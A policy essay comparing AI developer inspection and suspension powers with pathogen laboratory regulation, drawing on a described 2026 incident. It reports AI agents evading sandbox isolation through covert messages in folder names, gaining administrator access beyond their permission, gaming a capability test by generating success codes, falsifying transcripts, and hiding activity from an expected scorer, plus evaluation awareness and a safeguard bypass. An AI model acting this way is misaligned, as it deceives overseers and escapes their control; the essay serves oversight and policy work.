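- The weights. With these, an inspector can study the model's internal activity while it runs, or train it further to see what it could do. This can happen on the developer's own machines, so the inspector needn't take a copy away.

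### Model weights and training runs

To check how well a developer protects its weights, an inspector would start with a list of the systems that store them and the accounts that can read them, including those of contractors and AI agents. The inspector could then pick 20 entries from the access log and ask who used each account and why. An employee could also try to copy a large file of harmless data out of the protected system, to test whether anyone notices. The inspector could do all this without access to the weights.

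The list covers only the copies the developer knows about, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change the log. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a case where such tampering was a concern. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights over machines running one of the company's internal systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied data from that system for its investigation.

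For training runs, the main evidence is the record of which chips worked on which job, and for how long. Suppose a developer declares a run on 20,000 chips that lasted 60 days, with each chip capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 operations

This is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. But if the inspector infers from the electricity bills that the same chips were in use for 150 days, they could have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, and the inspector should ask about the other 90 days. The explanation may be innocent, since developers also use their chips for failed experiments and for serving customers. To check, the inspector would need the logs of individual jobs and the saved versions of the model.

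Training records can also contain early signs of bad behaviour. According to METR, OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026, two months before the attack. An inspector who sampled training transcripts in June might have noticed this activity.

### Capability tests and safeguards

An inspector can learn little from a score on a test of dangerous capabilities without the tasks, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the transcripts. The inspector also needs to query the exact version of the model the developer tested, preferably without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a skill.

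Repeating a few tests would catch only large errors. If a developer reports a 12% success rate and the inspector reruns 50 tasks chosen at random, the standard error is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.046

Any result between about 3% and 21% would be consistent with the developer's figure. A full rerun would be more precise, but it would repeat any mistakes in the test itself.

An inspector who saw only the scores from ExploitGym would miss two serious problems. In this test, which OpenAI's agents were given, a model has to break into software using a particular flaw. First, a score can understate what a model can do. METR reports the test designers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into this way. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, a model that scores 60% has solved about 92% of the ones it could solve. Second, a high score could be false. The agents worked out how to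 generate the secret codes that proved success, and METR believes they could have got full marks just by submitting them.

Inspectors can more easily check the safeguards on a released model without warning the developer. An inspector can open an ordinary customer account and try to get forbidden help. The developer should also provide samples of conversations that its filters did and didn't flag, and records of how quickly staff responded. But filters that stop every known trick may fail against a new one, and customers with special permissions may face weaker filters than the inspector does.

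An inspector also has to check where a developer has switched off its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, was already publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the test. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it didn't investigate this.

### Internal use and test environments

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. To cover such models, an inspector would need a list of every model version running inside the company, with each version's permissions and monitoring. The inspector could compare this list with the computing logs to find undeclared versions.

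METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best precedent for this part of an inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, but couldn't make these deployments very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

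For test environments, the developer would show inspectors a network diagram and the results of attempts to escape. OpenAI's agents each worked in a separate sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, but they could all install software from the same internal store, Artifactory, which didn't keep its users apart. Agents discovered that they could create folders there and use the folder names as messages. Like the drains at Pirbright, Artifactory connected areas that the safety plan treated as separate.

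An inspector probably wouldn't have found this from documents alone. They would have needed a list of every service the sandboxes could contact. They could then have put harmless test programs in two sandboxes and tried to pass a message between them.

A recent repair could also have falsely reassured an inspector. According to METR, an agent gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw and moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted experiments on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. An inspector who arrived on 7 July could have read an accurate account of the repair without learning that the agents had another way to communicate.

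### Incident records and the safety framework

An inspector should see near misses as well as serious incidents, and should compare the incident log with outages, security tickets and complaints from outsiders. Otherwise the developer's choice of labels could hide a problem. For example, the developer could have logged the 4 July outage as a reliability fault. The log also can't include anything nobody noticed.

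Incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that monitors its agents closely may record more incidents than a careless one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has found dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants all developers to log them systematically. A shared definition of an incident would make the counts more useful.

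Finally, inspectors would check whether the developer follows its published safety framework. If the framework requires a test before staff use a new model, inspectors can compare the date of the test with the first use in the logs. Minutes and interviews can show whether managers saw the result before deciding whether to allow that use. However, a developer can fully comply with a framework that requires very little.

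An annual audit under the FRONTIER Act would share this weakness, but an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the precautions are adequate. Under the House of Representatives text, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody can measure those quantities, as Carpenter and Ezell argued about AI risks in general, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

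Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, proposes something easier to check. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a developer makes specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four, all about whether a model tries to undermine its developer's control:

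1. Training didn't reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning that led to it.

A single transcript could disprove the third claim, but proving it is much harder because a search that finds nothing may have missed an attempt the model concealed. The claims cover only one kind of danger, so an inspector would need other claims for theft and misuse.

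### What METR could establish at OpenAI

METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn with generous but limited access. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days there over three visits. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July.

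| Access | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Documents and data | Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board |
| Logs | About 1,300 transcripts, with the models' written reasoning |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Queries | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype behind about 95% of the agents involved |
| Internal systems | No direct access, but METR could ask for more data |

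OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the prototype either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant METR couldn't run the model again with one condition changed, for example with no impossible tasks.

METR still traced the attack from a single agent's request for help to an operation involving hundreds of agents. It also found a likely motive. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the secret codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

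For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, some of which were also in the first set. METR then took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. It estimated from this that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An inspector could use the same check on any records that a company has selected.

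Nobody could have read all the transcripts. METR says that many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, then someone reading 250 words a minute would need:

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ≈ 7.8 million minutes

That is about 65 working years. METR instead used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material. It estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for one chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

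METR's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. An authority deciding whether to let the work restart would need to know most of this. OpenAI's own report covers more, but METR did not see it before publication. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the report's key findings.

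OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no fee, but acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting.

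Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that no other industry would call the investigation independent. They have a point about the terms, since OpenAI could have refused further access at any time. But the findings embarrassed OpenAI, so it evidently didn't use its powers to remove everything unwelcome. The investigation's narrow scope seems a bigger weakness than the redactions.

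### Models that recognise a test

Laboratory staff may work more carefully when an inspector is watching, but the inspection doesn't affect how the bacteria behave. An AI model, however, might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could seem harmless to testers and then act differently in use.

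A small calculation shows how badly this could mislead an inspector. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks. With 300 realistic tests, the chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Now suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The rate in testing falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a clean result rises to:

0.999^300 ≈ 74%

Making tests harder for a model to distinguish from real work would help more than running more tests of the same kind. Transcripts of actual internal use provide the most realistic evidence, which is one reason to give inspectors access to logs.

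A model's written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that it may be in a test, and an inspector can search for these. But a model may also detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, meaning access to the model's internals. Researchers can then look for internal activity associated with being tested, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic used a similar method on its Mythos Preview model. The result needs careful interpretation, because suppressing this activity may affect other behaviour too.

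The agents in the Hugging Face attack expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained at least one false entry, in which the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but an inspector who relies on transcripts needs a second record that the agents can't access, such as a network log.

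### Changes between visits

A laboratory may keep the same strain, rooms and freezers for years, but AI models keep changing, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. This also matters for inspections, because a change made in an afternoon could make last month's test results irrelevant. In July 2026, an attack on another company followed OpenAI's repair of Artifactory within five days.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have to report at least every six months, and send a supplementary report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding no longer held. The Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model. These rules are sensible, but an IVO can correct its findings only if it learns that something has changed, so it would need a continuous feed of information as well as visits twice a year.

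Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each model they test and list the conditions their findings depend on, such as which filters were on and which systems the AI agents could reach. The developer would then have to report any change to those conditions. These reports would resemble amendments to a laboratory's registration, but there would be far more of them, so the authority would probably have to let minor changes go ahead without review.

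Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It recommends that outside evaluators work inside the company throughout development, with the same access as employees.

### Who could carry out the inspection

State inspectors with legal powers would be closest to the pathogen model. No country has an AI inspectorate like the UK's Health and Safety Executive, but the European Commission has had some of an inspectorate's powers since August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can request access, including to source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent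 experts to carry out the evaluations. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has received isn't enough. The articles that set out these powers don't mention entering premises or making staff answer questions, so they are better suited to checking a model's capabilities than to finding out what engineers knew about an insecure sandbox.

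Government AI security institutes have more practice testing models. Their staff can hold security clearances and learn about threats from intelligence agencies, which would help them test for weapons risks. But the UK's institute relies on developers' cooperation, so a company could withhold a model or logs without breaking the law.

IVOs would have stronger rights on paper. The largest developers would have to give them prompt access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably needed for their work. A developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to disclose any significant limits on its access. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The IVO would assess internal use as well as released models, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

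Annual auditors would have similar access to answer a narrower question, but developers could stop them from taking notes or copying files. The bill forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. An auditor might still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. Audits under the Illinois law are due to begin in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, argues that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating developers.

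| Examiner | Source of access | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | Tests of models, and demands for documents | No express right to enter premises or compel interviews in these articles |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers' agreement | Weapons and cybersecurity tests | Developers can refuse |
| IVO | FRONTIER Act, if passed | Continuous review of precautions | The developer chooses it |
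| Annual auditor | FRONTIER Act, if passed; Illinois law from 2028 | Comparing conduct with promises | A weak framework can pass |
| Embedded evaluator | Agreement with the company | Training and internal use | The company sets the terms |

A government could have an institute run the tests that involve state secrets, private specialists examine code and training data, and a state inspector enter the building and demand answers. The authority, not the developer, should choose the private specialists.

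### What happened to the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture appears not to meet this standard. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments.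 Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, tests or internal use.
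- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and can set its own priorities within that run. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

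The four assessors have more access than outside testers usually get, but less than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

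In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work for OpenAI than independent assessment, which seems right given who will mainly use its findings. Under the publication terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

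A British inspector can require a laboratory technician to answer questions, and the employer doesn't have to confirm the answers. Anyone at OpenAI who wants to warn an evaluator has less protection. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator would learn less from frightened staff.

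### Recruitment and secrecy

All these bodies would recruit from a small group of people. *Trust but Verify* had 13 writers and five advisers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's emergency services office, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an inspector who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a public inspectorate would need similar rules.

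Funding is a related problem. Most evaluators are small non-profit groups, and CNBC quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for their work. Developers could pay, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's fees is easier for that developer to influence. The authority could avoid most of this influence by charging all developers a levy and spending it on inspectors it chose. Judging by METR's computing bill, the levy would probably have to cover much more than salaries.

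Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an inspector who knows how one company trains its models could help a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

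The measures under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. An observer might discourage employees from speaking freely. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and inspectors could no longer compare companies. FSAP's inspectors learn what good practice looks like by comparing the facilities they inspect.

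A regulator can be allowed to see material that is withheld from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive an IVO's report at the same time as the developer, and federal officials could see the unredacted version and the supporting material. The public would get a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. No regulator has a right to the full reports of embedded evaluators, so if OpenAI removes evidence from one, no public authority is guaranteed to see it.

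## Suspending and revoking permission

An inspector who finds a serious fault needs a way to stop the work. In the US select agent programme (FSAP), suspending or revoking a laboratory's registration does this, because the laboratory can't legally keep its own bacteria without it. AI developers in the United States aren't licensed, so the bills in Congress would instead let officials or judges issue orders against particular models.

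### Closing a laboratory

The health department's rule, in FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, gives four grounds for suspending or revoking a registration:

1. The laboratory, its responsible official or an owner is a restricted person.
2. A federal agency reasonably suspects one of them of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of working for a foreign power.
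3. The laboratory doesn't meet the programme's requirements.
4. Officials decide that closure is necessary to protect public health and safety.

The third ground gives the programme most of its power over ordinary laboratories. If inspectors find untrained staff or a faulty filter, officials can act without showing that the breach is likely to make anyone ill.

The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents named in the order and secure them against theft, loss and release. It must also follow the government's instructions for disposing of them. After a revocation, the laboratory would have to transfer the agents to another registered holder or destroy them.

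The laboratory has 30 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, whose decision is final within the government, according to CustomsMobile's *Administrative review*. The rule sets no deadline for that decision. A revocation stays in force during the appeal, and so does a suspension under the agriculture department's version of the rule, in eCFR's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*. A laboratory that had done nothing wrong could therefore stay closed for months.

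The Federal Select Agent Program rarely revokes permission. It reserves revocation for the most serious circumstances and for repeated failures, for example when a laboratory is unwilling or unable to meet the rules.

In Canada the health minister can suspend or revoke a licence under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act. The minister may issue a licence only for work that poses no undue risk to public health or safety, so Canadian licensing also starts from a judgement about risk, before any harm has occurred.

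### Fort Detrick and Texas A&M

The US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, lost its permission to work with select agents in July 2019. A flood in May 2018 had wrecked the steam plant that sterilised its waste water. The laboratory replaced the plant with a chemical system, which required new procedures. In June 2019 CDC inspectors found that staff weren't consistently following the new procedures, and that the system had mechanical faults and leaks. The Army said the leaks had stayed inside the laboratory and nobody had been hurt.

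The CDC didn't have to prove otherwise before it suspended all the laboratory's select agent work, including research on Ebola virus and plague. It acted because containment fell short of the rules. It allowed limited work to resume after about four months, in November 2019, and restored full operations after more than eight, in late March 2020. Reopening in stages let the CDC check whether the corrections worked on a few projects before it allowed the rest.

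The CDC acted much later at Texas A&M University because the university had not reported that one of its researchers had contracted brucellosis. The CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007 and all its select agent work at the end of June, more than a year after the infection. Investigators then found unapproved experiments and people who had access without federal approval. The university paid $1 million in 2008. The power to suspend is therefore of little use unless incident reports or inspections reveal the problem.

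### Orders against AI models

The FRONTIER Act, as the House of Representatives received it in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow this. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days.

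The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also judges whether it does.

A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only by making a new finding on the facts at the time. On the first finding alone, a developer could lose the use of a model for:

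45 + 90 = 135 days

A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful. It generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, and a lawsuit wouldn't automatically pause the final order.

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. An order can also be narrow, such as banning one use of a model or allowing use only while a particular safeguard is on. This would permit a staged reopening like the one at Fort Detrick. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

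Anthropic's draft bill would give the decision to a judge from the start. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to show that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that a company the bill would regulate wrote these demanding tests. A judge would be a useful check on a government that wanted to punish a company, but officials would need a technical case ready before they could act.

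The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Some others require no damage, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown or hiding what it is doing from a monitor.

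The department's order would have to be proportionate, and could range from cutting off one account to shutting down the whole system. The bill sets no expiry date for the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its being issued. The department would have to verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

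### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has come close to revoking permission for AI models once. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards so that the partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

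On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

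The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this case as the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

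According to Mayer Brown (2026), the letter relied on a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule under which the department can require a licence for specific exports. It isn't clear that either covers a model running on its developer's servers. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and that the department has previously said potential access isn't a release.

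Anthropic complied and began working with the government. In the company's tests, several older or weaker models could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused a larger number of harmless programming requests.

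The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

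The sequence was much like Fort Detrick's, with an abrupt stop, a correction, a partial reopening and then a full one. But at Fort Detrick, the CDC was enforcing published rules after an inspection. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls on Anthropic and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

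The public evidence would not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard, because a demonstration that a model can find known flaws falls well short of showing that a catastrophe is imminent. Officials may have had other evidence that they didn't publish. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticised the secrecy, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and set out in law.

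### What an order would stop

The effect of an order depends on where the model is and who is running it:

| State of the model | What an order could stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| In training | The training run | Saved versions from which training could resume |
| Used internally | Access by staff and AI agents | The weights, and anything agents had already done elsewhere |
| Served to customers | Access through the developer and its cloud providers | The weights, and answers customers had already received |
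| Published as open weights | The developer's own service and downloads | Every copy that others had downloaded |

A developer can pause training without losing much work, because it saves versions of the model as it goes. The main direct cost is idle hardware. If a run uses 20,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, a 45-day pause costs:

20,000 × $2 × 24 × 45 ≈ $43 million

Ignoring the order for the same period could cost $450 million in fines under the FRONTIER Act. A company that expected to lose a much larger market to a competitor might still be tempted to ignore it, but prison is harder to treat as a business expense. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the Act also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by distilling the forbidden model into another one.

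Stopping internal use would require the developer to end every job that uses the model and close the accounts of its AI agents. Finding the jobs it doesn't know about would be the difficult part. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also active on another company's computers, where OpenAI couldn't simply switch them off. A complete ban might also slow the investigation, since METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the transcripts. An order would need an exception for supervised research into the incident.

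Customer access is the easiest thing to stop, as the June case showed. Cloud providers may also offer the model, and Anthropic had to restore access separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. A FRONTIER Act order would bind a provider that knew about the order and kept helping the developer.

In the first three cases the weights stay where they are, and someone could still steal them. The AI bills only partly match FSAP's duty to secure the agents. The FRONTIER Act counts storage among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, but its clause on emergency orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. An order could make further use depend on better security, but it apparently couldn't require a developer that had stopped using the model to delete the weights or move them somewhere safer.

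The Kill Switch Act would instead require the developer to preserve the weights and the system's records. This makes sense because investigators may need to run the model again to learn what went wrong. A law could also require the developer to encrypt the weights and give the keys to someone else, much like sealing a laboratory's freezer.

An order against an open-weight model would come too late for the copies already downloaded. A FRONTIER Act order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so even the rule on modified versions wouldn't cover a stranger who had downloaded the model and was retraining it alone. Officials would have to act before such a model was published.

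### Models that people depend on

A developer will take the threat of suspension seriously only if it believes officials would carry it out. Closing the Fort Detrick laboratory delayed research, but hospitals did not rely on it for daily work such as writing patients' notes. If hospitals, firms and government offices all used the same AI model every day, officials would know that a suspension order could hurt people immediately, while the danger it prevented might never have materialised.

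The June 2026 controls were a fairly easy test, because Fable 5 was only three days old and Anthropic's other models remained available. But Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products might face interruptions, especially if their software automatically switched to the newest model. The firm advised them to find every connection to the two models, and to check contracts, data rules and testing requirements before moving to a substitute. A hospital that had spent months testing one model couldn't safely complete those steps overnight.

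Users' dependence weakens the threat of a shutdown. Suppose a shutdown would prevent a disaster that costs $1 billion, but would cost users $20 million a day for 45 days, or $900 million. Counting only these costs, officials should act if they think the disaster is more than 90% likely. If users had tested backups that cut their losses to $2 million a day, the total would be $90 million and the threshold would fall to 9%. Real decisions also involve deaths and very uncertain probabilities, but good backups could do more than a larger fine to make the threat credible.

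The US House of Representatives bill accounts for part of this problem. When the Department of Homeland Security writes its rules, it would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version or backup system. But the bill puts the duties on AI companies rather than on the hospital, which needs a plan for its patients.

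European financial law offers a better precedent. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support critical functions. An AI law could require the same of hospitals and public agencies. Their backup should ideally come from a different developer, because an older version of the same model may have the fault that led to the suspension.

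Governments depend on AI models too. The CDC's closure of an Army laboratory shows that one part of a government can halt another's work. But a FRONTIER Act order could exempt particular users, so officials could halt public access to a model and keep using it themselves. Such an exemption would make an order easier to issue. It might be reasonable if the danger came from malicious customers, but much less so if the model itself were escaping control.

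Using the power can also harm diplomatic relations. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers saw the June controls as an American "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. If foreign customers leave for that reason, later US orders will affect fewer of the models in use.

### Who has to prove what

A registered laboratory may work only while it meets the rules, whereas an AI developer under the FRONTIER Act could carry on unless the government showed that a catastrophe was imminent. This difference matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous a fault is. The CDC could keep Fort Detrick closed until the laboratory had corrected its faults. Under the AI bill, the developer could resume work if the Secretary couldn't make the required finding within 45 days, because the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary couldn't issue another on the same facts.

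If the Secretary had stopped the models involved in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, the order would have lapsed by 4 September. METR published its investigation on 26 August, so the Secretary would have had at most nine days to use the findings. METR had not examined whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

A standing permission would also have let the authority act earlier. An agent gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store on 26 June, more than two weeks before the attack. If a licence had required secure isolation, that breach alone could have justified suspending the tests. As at Texas A&M, though, the authority would have had to know about the breach.

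The case against a standing permission is that officials could abuse the power to withdraw it. FSAP's fourth ground, protecting public health and safety, is broad, and a similar clause for AI would give the government power over a handful of very valuable companies. The Center for American Progress points to the Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026 and warns that a president could favour one developer over another. An appeal to the department that issued the suspension would be poor protection. A wrongful suspension could also hurt an AI developer more than a pathogen lab, because customers who leave may not come back.

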